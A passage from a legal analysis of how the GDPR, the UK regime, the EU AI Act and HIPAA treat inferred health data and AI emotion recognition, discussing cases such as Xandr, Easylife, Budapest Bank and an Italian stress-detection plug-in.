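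The Court reasons that a narrower rule would be easy to avoid. If Article 9 covered only data that state a condition outright, a company could work entirely from proxies, as pregnancy prediction does. A test based on the company's intention would also be easy to avoid, because intentions are hard to prove and can easily be redescribed, and a data set that one company collected innocently may go to a buyer with other plans. It makes sense to cover false conclusions too, because a woman can lose a promotion as easily when her employer wrongly believes she is pregnant as when she is.

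These replies are convincing when a company draws a health inference or passes the data to someone who will. They are much weaker for a grocer who packs and delivers a gluten-free loaf but never analyses the order. A consent box adds very little protection for that customer, since the GDPR's general rules already restrict reuse of the order for an incompatible purpose. National courts could use *NADA Austria* to exclude the weakest cases, but a grocer can't yet be confident that they will.

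### Xandr and Easylife

Regulators have applied these ideas to an input that practically gives the conclusion away and to one that required guesswork.

Grindr is a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. It sold advertising space through real-time bidding, an automated auction in which companies receive data about a user and bid to show them an advertisement. Xandr, an advertising technology company that now belongs to Microsoft, took part on both the selling and buying sides. Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr €8.6 million on 2 October 2026, after a 2020 complaint by the Norwegian Consumer Council. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.

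The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) summarises the decision. The data included at least the fact that someone was using Grindr, together with an advertising ID and an IP address. The authority treated these as data concerning sexual orientation, without having to show that Xandr had labelled anybody as gay. It held Xandr liable as a joint controller, meaning a company that shares responsibility for how and why the data are processed. It found that Xandr had breached Article 6, because it had no legal basis for the processing, and Article 9, because no valid exception applied. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. The authority held that each joint controller must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing.

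That last point matters for any business that buys data or scores from others. For example, a retailer that bought a pregnancy score from a data broker could not assume that the broker had asked the customer.

The British catalogue retailer Easylife treated certain purchases as signs of a health condition. If a customer bought a jar opener or a dinner tray, for example, Easylife inferred that the person might have arthritis and phoned to sell them joint patches. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that Easylife had profiled about 145,000 customers in this way without their knowledge or consent. In October 2022 the ICO fined the company £1.35 million for processing special category data unlawfully and without transparency, and a separate £130,000 for unwanted marketing calls.

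Easylife appealed, and in 2023 the ICO agreed to reduce the larger penalty to £250,000. Because the two sides settled, no tribunal ruled on whether a guess that someone has arthritis, based on their buying a jar opener, is health data. A jar opener is an innocuous purchase, and many buyers don't have arthritis. Easylife's problem arose because it inferred arthritis from the purchase and acted on that inference.

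The ICO gives an organisation's intent more weight than the CJEU does. Under its guidance, an organisation processes special category data if it sets out to infer something in one of the categories, or intends to treat people differently because of such an inference, however confident it is in the result. A British grocer that delivers gluten-free bread without trying to infer anything about its customers' health is therefore in a safer position than a German one. The UK kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but CJEU judgments given after 2020 do not bind its courts, which may still take them into account.

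### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considered legislation to overturn the Court's approach. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, leaked in November 2025. For most of the special categories, including health, the draft would have limited Article 9's protection to data that directly reveal a trait. Article 9 would still have covered a hospital diagnosis, but probably not the shop's pregnancy score or Easylife's arthritis guesses.

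The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published later that month. Instead, it proposed two new exceptions to Article 9. One is for biometric checks that remain under the person's sole control. The other is for special category data that end up in the development or operation of an AI system even though the developer took steps to keep them out. The developer would have to remove such data on finding them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the system's outputs. This second exception would be of little use to a company like the shop, which produces health data on purpose.

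The Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, on which all the GDPR's other rules depend. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the existing definition in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council's position was more generous towards AI developers. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it opens up personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy, and the campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects to "massive loopholes for AI".

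The Council must still negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. Until one takes effect, *Lindenapotheke* and *NADA Austria* determine which inferences about health the GDPR protects.

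## Emotions and other inferences outside the GDPR's sensitive list

Article 9 of the GDPR does not mention emotions, personality, intelligence, income or plans. A company that infers that someone is furious, shy or about to resign therefore needs an Article 9 exception only if the inference also falls into one of the listed categories. For emotions, the two realistic candidates are health data, because of what an emotion might reveal about the person, and biometric data, because software may have inferred the emotion from a face or a voice.

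### Where emotion ends and health begins

A single episode of anger is hard to describe as information about someone's health status, because healthy people get angry too. For example, a bank that detects that a caller is angry about a charge learns nothing about her health.

Persistent sadness is different, because low mood that lasts for weeks is a main symptom of depression and a standard item on screening questionnaires. A company that stores a sadness score from every conversation for a month holds something close to a completed questionnaire, even if each score is trivial on its own. Together, the scores are probably health data under *Lindenapotheke*, where the CJEU required only a certain degree of probability.

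The Article 29 Working Party made a similar distinction in its 2015 advice on health apps. It thought that a step count from a single walk would not normally be health data, but that sensor readings become health data once somebody can use them, alone or in combination, to draw conclusions about a person's health or health risks. Its examples of health data also included emotional capacity, a phrase broad enough to cover some lasting traits, such as being unable to control one's temper.

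Stress is the hardest of the three to classify, because the word covers both a bad afternoon and a condition for which doctors sign people off work. It makes more sense to ask whether the inference reveals anything about the person's health beyond the moment than to read the definition of health data literally. On that test, a stress score for one afternoon is ordinary personal data, while a prediction of which employees will soon need sick leave is health data. Read literally, the definition would cover both, since it includes information on a "physiological state" and a watch that infers stress from a heartbeat is measuring a bodily process. But anger also raises the heart rate, so the literal reading would turn every emotion into health data, including anger expressed in a letter of complaint.

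*The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU* (Kolman, 2025) points out that the literature has no agreed definition of an emotion, which makes it difficult to say what counts as one. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann, Sears and colleagues, 2023) regards information about emotions as sensitive by nature and sees its absence from the GDPR's list of sensitive data as a gap in protection.

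Regulators have focused more on the software's purpose. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EU's data protection supervisor called for a ban on AI that infers emotions, with exceptions for certain health and research uses. The Hungarian authority took a similar view in a case against a bank. According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), the authority considered such software acceptable only in rare situations, such as treating some patients. Judging software by its purpose avoids classifying each emotion, but Article 9 still requires that classification.

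The caller's anger is ordinary personal data under almost any of these views. The status of the worker's data is less clear because the software scores every call they take. After six months, the employer could plot the worker's moods and notice a decline that looks like exhaustion or depression. The worker's record is therefore more likely than the caller's to become health data, although the software gives both the same label.

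The candidate's nervousness score from the interview is probably ordinary personal data too, because it does not distinguish everyday nerves from an anxiety disorder. It could count as health data if the vendor presented it as a measure of "psychological resilience", because the employer would then read it as a prediction about the candidate's mental health.

### Faces and voices as biometric data

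The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A template that software computes from a photograph to recognise the same face elsewhere meets this definition, but a photograph in a personnel file does not meet it merely because it shows a face.

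Even then, Article 9 applies only if the company's purpose is to identify someone. A company that uses software to score callers' anger usually isn't trying to identify them, because it already knows who they are or doesn't care.

Suppose a bank uses customers' voices both to check their identity and to judge their mood. The identity check falls under Article 9 because the bank compares the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint. The mood score comes from the same recording, and many customers would find it more intrusive, but it falls outside Article 9 because its purpose is not to identify the caller. This would be true even if the measurements behind the score were detailed enough to identify the caller and so met the definition of biometric data.

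Kolman notes that the AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require identification, so it covers far more emotion software than the GDPR's definition. The GDPR's rules on biometric data will rarely make an inferred emotion sensitive, and they do not apply to an emotion inferred from typed words.

### What protects ordinary personal data

A company that infers an emotion still needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A bank would struggle to argue that a contract makes the inference necessary, because it can run an account without knowing how its customers feel. Most companies would instead rely on legitimate interest, which requires them to have a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's own interests do not outweigh it. Necessity is hard to show for emotion software, because a call centre, for example, can ask callers whether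 they were satisfied.

Consent is the main alternative. A caller could consent at the start of a call, provided that refusing had no consequences. Consent is much less suitable for the worker or the candidate, who may feel unable to refuse someone who controls their job or might offer them one.

The principle of purpose limitation restricts what a company may do with recordings it already has. If it told callers that it was recording them to settle disputes, it can analyse their emotions only if that use is compatible with the original purpose or has a separate justification, such as consent. The company must also tell callers about the analysis.

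People can object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If the processing is for direct marketing, the company must stop without asking for reasons.

Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a 2023 case about credit scores, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

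The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant automated decision. After *SCHUFA Holding*, Article 22 applies to a vendor whose nervousness score in practice decides who gets a second interview, even if a recruiter sends the rejection email. Article 22 also covers dismissing a call-centre worker over anger scores, unless a manager really considers the case. It doesn't cover moving an angry caller up the queue, because the effect is too minor.

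### The Budapest Bank decision

Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH) applied most of these rules to emotion software on 8 February 2022. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and software analysed the new recordings every night. It searched for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state, according to the official English summary, the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The software also registered silences and people talking over each other, and measured speed, volume and tone, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

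The software then listed customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the list to decide whom to call back and ask what was wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

The bank's aim of calling unhappy customers to sort out their problems seems harmless. But its privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention, with nothing of substance about voice analysis, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The bank admitted that it had not told callers about the AI, and said that doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long.

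NAIH found that the bank had breached eleven provisions of the GDPR:

| GDPR provisions | What they require | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 5(1)(a) and 6(1) | Lawful processing with a valid legal basis | Relied on legitimate interest without properly weighing customers' interests |
| Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | Limits on using data for new purposes | Analysed emotions in recordings it had described as serving other purposes |
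| Articles 12(1) and 13 | Clear information for the people concerned | Left the emotion analysis out of its privacy notice |
| Articles 21(1) and 21(2) | A right to object, including to marketing | Gave customers no technical means of objecting |
| Articles 24(1), 25(1) and 25(2) | Safeguards built into the system | Identified high risks but adopted no effective safeguards |

The bank had carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing and had concluded that the risk was high, but it had not put its safeguards into practice. The breach of the marketing rule is more surprising, since the bank was not advertising anything in these calls. NAIH reasoned that keeping customers satisfied counted as marketing because it helped the bank keep their business.

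The software's accuracy also affected the outcome. NAIH considered the software poor at predicting emotions, and therefore unsuitable for achieving the bank's aims in a way proportionate to customers' rights. Research on error rates is thus directly relevant to the legal question, because a company can hardly call an inference necessary if it is usually wrong. More accurate software would remove this objection but would be more intrusive.

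The software also analysed employees' voices to measure their performance, and NAIH objected that the employees lacked adequate safeguards too. The authority required the bank to limit this analysis to what was necessary and to inform the employees.

NAIH fined the bank, as the data controller, 250 million forints (about €650,000). It also ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) reports that the fine was still Hungary's largest for a GDPR violation in May 2026.

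The official summary lists no breach of Article 9. The entry in the Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the same breaches plus Article 14. This suggests that NAIH treated the customers' anger as ordinary personal data, but the evidence is weak, because an authority that finds no legal basis under Article 6 can declare the processing unlawful without deciding whether Article 9 also applies.

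Article 22 is also missing from the list, even though NAIH described the ranking as automated decision-making. Lewis Silkin doubts that description because employees reviewed the calls before contacting anyone. Under the later *SCHUFA Holding* judgment, the ranking might count as a decision if staff simply followed its order, but a courtesy call seems unlikely to affect a customer as seriously as a refused loan.

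NAIH hinted that only informed and freely given consent could justify analysing emotions in calls, but it did not hold that the practice is always unlawful. CMS says companies that prefer to rely on legitimate interest must tell people beforehand, because the right to object is useless once a short analysis is over. Budapest Bank's customers could not have objected to its overnight analysis because they did not know about it.

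NAIH has since reviewed how Hungarian banks use AI, including how they check the accuracy of their models. In a 2025 report on algorithms, cited by Kolman, the Dutch data protection authority called AI emotion recognition "questionable and risky".

### Seeing an inference

The GDPR's right of access covers inferences only if a conclusion someone else has drawn about a person counts as that person's data. The CJEU has given two answers to that question that are not easy to reconcile.

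*YS and Others* (C-141/12), decided in 2014 under the law that preceded the GDPR, concerned people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. An immigration officer had written an internal memo about each application, setting out facts about the applicant and a legal analysis. The Court held that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so people can check whether their data are accurate, and that an applicant could not check or correct a legal analysis in that way.

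*Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in 2017, makes it a much weaker argument that this reasoning extends to an anger score because the score is the company's own analysis of the caller's voice. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It said that the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, as long as they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect.

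An anger score is much more like the examiner's comment than the immigration officer's memo, because it assesses the person and the company uses it to decide how to treat them. The caller and the worker should therefore be able to obtain their scores, as should the candidate who was scored for nervousness. The same applies to guesses about personality or income. *YS and Others* may still matter for a company's reasoning about what to do with a score, such as a lawyer's note on whether it justifies dismissal.

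The candidate learns little from a number alone, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerns what a company must add to it. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data to reach the result.

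Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. In the interview, for example, the vendor might have to tell the candidate that long pauses raised the nervousness score, and that shorter pauses would have kept it below the cut-off. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

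The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions covered by Article 22. The candidate is therefore in a much stronger position than the caller, who can probably see the anger score but may not be able to find out how the software produced it.

### Correcting an opinion

*Nowak* limits the right to correction. A candidate cannot use the GDPR to correct a wrong exam answer, because the script accurately records what the candidate knew at the time. The Court said that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. Its examples of inaccuracy include an examination body mixing up two candidates' scripts and comments that do not properly record the examiner's evaluation.

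Suppose the caller was not angry but has a loud voice. If the software confused her voice with the worker's, the company has to correct the score, just as the examination body would have to correct a mix-up of scripts. If there was no mix-up, the company can reply that the score accurately records what the software estimated. The caller's best response is that the score was meant to tell staff how she felt, and that it is wrong for that purpose.

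Her argument is stronger if the database entry reads "angry" than if it reads "estimated probability of anger: 0.8", because the first entry presents a guess as a fact. The CJEU has not ruled on either kind of entry.

The caller would also struggle to prove the inference wrong, because no test will show that she was calm. Her own account is usually the best evidence, but a company may be reluctant to accept it, particularly from a job candidate who has good reason to deny being nervous. The GDPR lets people add a statement to complete their data, so she could at least ask the company to record that she disagrees.

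Objecting may be more useful than correcting, since a successful objection stops the company from using the score whether or not it is accurate. Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed going further, with a right to reasonable inferences. All these remedies depend on people knowing that an inference exists. A Budapest Bank customer would have had to ask about the score within 45 days, without any sign that there was one.

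### Bystanders and smart glasses

Informing people is harder still when the company has no relationship with them. Smart glasses can film strangers, and an app could use the footage to tell the wearer that the person opposite looks sad or bored. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, describes combining such glasses with facial or voice recognition as a high risk to people's rights in public spaces. In its 2023 guidelines on policing, the EDPB had already opposed using facial recognition to infer emotions, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*.

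The 2026 statement is not binding, but its reasoning about responsibility would apply to an emotion app. The GDPR exempts someone who wears the glasses for purely personal purposes, but not the company that provides the AI. The EDPB considers that the company may be a controller when it analyses an image that includes other people to answer the wearer's question. The company cannot leave it to the wearer to inform those people.

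Such a company would have trouble finding a legal basis. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the EDPB considers valid consent from bystanders difficult to obtain, and legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. The EDPB gives the same warning about commercial uses that go beyond the service the wearer asked for. The warning does not cover an emotion reading that the wearer did ask for, so the provider would have some room to argue for legitimate interest. It would still have to explain how a stranger on a train could learn of the analysis in time to object. Budapest Bank failed on the same point even though it was speaking to its customers by phone.

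The Digital Omnibus may loosen the law on training emotion software. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that member states support changes that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training and remove an unconditional right to object. If these changes become law, developers could find it easier to train emotion software on footage of strangers or recordings of calls. Anyone using the finished software to score a particular person would still need a separate legal basis.

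## Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the software that produces an emotion score, whatever the score's status under the GDPR. It bans this software at work and in education, classes it as high-risk everywhere else, and requires companies to tell people when they are exposed to it. The Act calls a company that develops such software a provider and a company that uses it a deployer.

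### What counts as emotion recognition

Under Article 3(39), an emotion recognition system is an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains this definition most fully. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the Act differently.

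Software identifies an emotion when it matches a face or voice to a pattern programmed in advance, and infers one when it has learned from data how to detect it. The Act covers both. Because the Act refers to purpose, however, the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the workplace ban covers software that detects emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program for transcribing meetings.

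Recital 18 of the Act lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction. The Commission does not treat the list as complete, and a vendor cannot avoid the rules by claiming that its system detects an angry "attitude" rather than an emotion. It is less certain whether the rules cover moods, because neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines distinguish them from emotions.

The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a haulage company can use a camera to detect drowsy drivers. It also excludes merely detecting an expression. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that infers from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy counts as emotion recognition. An employer could exploit this distinction to evade the rules by having software count smiles and letting a manager decide who is unhappy.

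The exclusion of physical states also puts many health inferences outside these rules. The Commission states that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. The shop's pregnancy score is also outside the rules, both because pregnancy is a physical state and because purchases are not biometric data.

Depression is harder to classify. The guidelines treat software for detecting burnout or depression at work as prohibited, which assumes that such software infers emotions. But depression is an illness, so a vendor could cite the Commission's remark about sickness in its defence. That defence would be weak if the software detected sadness in a person's voice, and stronger if it relied on something like slowed speech and never estimated a feeling.

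The definition of an emotion recognition system in Article 3(39) includes intentions, but the workplace ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks intentions seem to fall outside it, and gives the example of software that predicts whether employees plan to resign from their faces in video calls. That software is illegal on the Commission's reading but only high-risk on the literal one.

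The last element, biometric data, covers information drawn from faces, voices, gestures, gait, heartbeats and brain activity. The Act's definition, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify someone. However, recital 14 says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for disregarding this. If the GDPR's requirement applied, software that detects anger in a voice but cannot identify the speaker would fall outside the ban.

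The Commission answers in a footnote that each law's definition applies within that law. This fits the aim of the ban better, because a worker whose employer tracks her anger is no better off if the software cannot identify her by her voice.

### Typed words and typing rhythm

Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and education. It doesn't use the word "biometric" or the defined term "emotion recognition system", so read on its own, it would cover software that scores employees' emails for anger.

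The European Commission reads the ban as limited to emotion inference from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Under its guidelines, the ban does not cover analysis of written text but does cover analysis of keystrokes, because the way someone types is a behavioural trait. An employer may therefore use software that looks for anger in the wording of an employee's message, but not software that detects anger from how fast or hard she typed it. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, which enforces the ban in that country, also limits it to biometric data in its guidance, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*.

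There is a good legal argument for reading the ban as limited to biometric data. Recital 44, which explains the ban, refers to inferring emotions from such data. Without this limit, the ban could also have odd results, such as covering an email program that warns an employee that her draft sounds angry, even if nobody else sees the warning. And people have more control over what they write than over a tremor in their voice, so software that analyses a voice can reveal more than they meant to disclose.

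One argument against the limit is that the drafters used a defined term in Article 50(3) but chose different words for the ban. The ban's purpose also weighs against the limit, since an employer has as much power over an employee who types as over one who speaks, and many people now do most of their work in writing.

Recital 44 gives two main reasons for concern about emotion software, that it is unreliable and that it is intrusive. In a small study by Dragut and colleagues, words were a better guide to people's feelings than faces. If that holds more widely, text analysis is more reliable than face analysis but also more intrusive. Its accuracy would be a reason to exclude text from the ban if the purpose is to prevent unreliable inferences, but not if the purpose is to keep workers' thoughts and feelings private.

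The Commission is probably right about what the drafters meant, given recital 44, but only the CJEU can settle the point. Article 2(11) allows member states to adopt laws that protect workers better, so a national parliament could extend the ban to text. Software that analyses workers' writing may also be high-risk under a separate heading of Annex III, on monitoring and evaluating workers.

Article 3(39) covers systems that infer intentions, including suicidal intent, but only from biometric data. A chat classifier that infers suicidal intent from typed words therefore falls outside the definition, and its operator has no duties under the Act's emotion rules, even though the label is very likely health data under the GDPR. The operator must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI system, but the Act does not require it to tell them that it is looking for suicidal intent.

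The classifier would become an emotion recognition system if the operator also measured hesitations between keystrokes, or added a voice mode and analysed the user's tone. Software that analysed only a transcript of the spoken words would probably stay outside the definition, since it would use only the kind of information found in a typed message.

### The ban at work and in education

The ban applies in settings where one side has power over the other. The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so that the ban covers home offices, vehicles and temporary sites, protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees, and applies during recruitment and probation.

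This makes the interview illegal. Nervousness is not on recital 18's list, but the list is illustrative, and the Commission gives anxiousness as an example in its discussion of students. The vendor might instead sell a conscientiousness score based on the same video. Conscientiousness is a personality trait, not an emotion, so the ban may not cover the score unless the software infers emotions to produce it. The product would still be high-risk because it is recruitment software.

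The Commission accepts that a call centre may use voice software to detect customers' anger, for example to help employees cope with angry customers, but may not use it to track the employees' own emotions. If the software analyses both voices in a call, the company would have to switch off the analysis of the employee's voice to comply with the ban.

Sometimes a deployer cannot avoid monitoring staff along with everyone else. Software that detects aggressive behaviour in a football stadium, for example, will also pick up the security guards. The Commission considers such systems outside the ban if they do not target employees, deployers take precautions, and the systems do not harm employees. A call centre that records each side of a conversation separately could hardly rely on this exception, because it can analyse only the customers.

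Scoring callers' emotions can still harm workers, because a manager may blame a worker whose callers are often angry by the end of the call. The ban doesn't apply because the software has not inferred the worker's own emotions, which leaves only the rules for software that evaluates workers.

Under the guidelines, a call centre may also use emotion recognition to train its staff if the results are never shared with HR and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion. This interpretation is generous to employers, because Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

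The Commission reads those two exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices and assistance such as helping an employee with autism understand colleagues' emotions, but not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who operates a dangerous machine if high stress would create a specific danger, but may not use the readings to judge that person's work. The employer must also check whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.

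In education, the ban covers schools, universities, vocational training and admissions tests. During an online exam, a university may track a student's eyes to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not use the same software to detect anxiety. The ban applies to a language-learning app that infers emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if people choose to use it themselves.

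### High-risk duties and notices elsewhere

The Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk, because Annex III lists it under biometrics. This covers systems that analyse the caller's emotions during a call, as well as advertising screens that choose what to show from a passer-by's expression. Such screens could still break the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people.

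Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also tell deployers how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The choice of measure matters because emotion software tends to agree with observers' judgments far better than with the speakers' own accounts of their emotions. A vendor that reported only agreement with observers would lead call centres to overestimate what the software can do.

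Article 50(3) also requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how to do this. The notice must reach everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. It can be text, speech or an icon. One of the guidelines' examples is a pop-up before a computer game that tells players the game records their faces and captures their emotions.

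The duty to give notice applies even if the company analyses a recording afterwards, so Budapest Bank's overnight analysis would have breached it. Article 50(3) requires only a statement that the system is in use, which would have added one sentence to the introduction of each call. The GDPR separately requires the company to explain why it uses the system. Giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

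The duty in Article 50(3) to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them has two gaps. It does not apply to systems that the law permits police to use for detecting or investigating crime, subject to safeguards. It also does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, because the Act does not count them as deployers. For example, a man who uses smart glasses on a train to find out whether the passenger opposite is bored does not have to tell her he is doing so.

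### Dates and maximum fines

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the regulation's preamble, the EU attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

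The duties for systems listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition systems, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law firm COBALT notes that the EU did not postpone the transparency duties. The Omnibus kept the ban on certain uses of emotion recognition and added two unrelated bans, one on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material.

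| Where the system operates | Main rule | In force from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Anywhere else | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Anywhere it is lawful | Notice to the people exposed | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

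The higher of the two amounts is the limit, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which it is the lower.

Until December 2027, a company can therefore analyse its callers' emotions without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it tells them and complies with the GDPR. Some products will have longer, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified which systems benefit from this grace period. The grace period gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, which is unfortunate because the software's main weakness is accuracy.

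The definition of emotion recognition may also become more detailed. The July transparency guidelines refer to separate Commission guidelines on high-risk systems for the definition, and Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes those as still a draft.

### Enforcement so far

Denmark's Agency for Digital Government announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The choice of telemarketing is not evidence that the inspections concerned emotion recognition, such as software that scores agents' voices. They could just as easily have concerned the manipulation of customers, because the agency also enforces the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and untargeted collection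 of facial images (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*).

Four days after the transparency rules, including the notice duty, took effect, Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor for them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

Vendors may not have taken the ban very seriously. Scott (2026), in *EU AI Act Shock*, alleged in April that they were still selling dashboards that infer call-centre agents' emotions from their voices, more than a year after the ban took effect. The article is a trade-press polemic, so it is weak evidence of how many European call centres use such products.

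An Italian case from May 2026 shows how the ban can influence a decision under data protection law. Myndoor, a company near Milan, sells employers a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. Employees who choose to activate it receive an estimate of their psychological stress, which the software infers from the wording of their messages. If at least ten employees had activated it, their employer could also request a weekly report on their average stress. Only one company had received such a report.

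In its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026*, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali) approved of the design that keeps individual results from employers. It found no breach, because the one company that received a report could not tell whose stress it described. But it could not rule out that another employer, particularly one with few staff, might work out who had used the plug-in. It therefore imposed no fine but warned Myndoor, as the controller of the data, that giving such reports to employers would likely violate the GDPR and Italian law.

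Italian law bars employers from collecting information irrelevant to a person's work, and the authority held that this includes the person's emotional state. It also held that an employer cannot claim to be practising preventive medicine, which is the company doctor's task. These rules apply however the employer learns of a worker's stress, so the authority did not need to decide whether typed messages are biometric data.

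The authority nevertheless cited Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, without mentioning the biometric limit. On the Commission's reading, the ban does not cover Myndoor, because the plug-in analyses written text. On a literal reading, the ban would probably cover the whole product, since it applies to selling such systems as well as using them. That would include the private feedback to employees that the authority accepted. The authority's position fits neither reading, because it treated the ban mainly as a reason to keep inferences about employees away from their employer.

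PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* presents the decision as a warning under the AI Act too, but the formal warning cites only the GDPR and the Italian data protection code. The warning is therefore poor authority for extending the AI Act's ban to text. Even if the Commission is right that the ban doesn't cover text, an Italian employer that wants stress reports based on its employees' messages still has to comply with employment and privacy rules.

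## Protected health information under HIPAA

Under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, protection depends mainly on who holds the information. The law protects a hospital's estimate that a patient is depressed, but not a chatbot company's identical estimate about the same person.

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. One of them, the Privacy Rule, restricts how organisations use and disclose protected health information.

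### How the definition works

*§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines protected health information through nested categories. The broadest is "health information", which can be spoken or recorded in any form. It must relate to someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, to their health care, or to payment for that care. A health care provider, health plan, employer, life insurer, school or other organisation on a fixed list must also have created or received it.

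"Individually identifiable health information" is narrower. It must identify the person, or there must be a reasonable basis to believe someone could use it to identify them. The list of organisations is also shorter: a provider, a health plan, an employer or a clearinghouse (a business that converts billing data from one format to another).

Protected health information (PHI) is individually identifiable health information in any medium, with a few exclusions. The definition does not specify who must hold the information, but the Privacy Rule applies only to covered entities and their business associates. HHS's *Protected Health Information* therefore describes PHI as information that a covered provider, plan or clearinghouse maintains.

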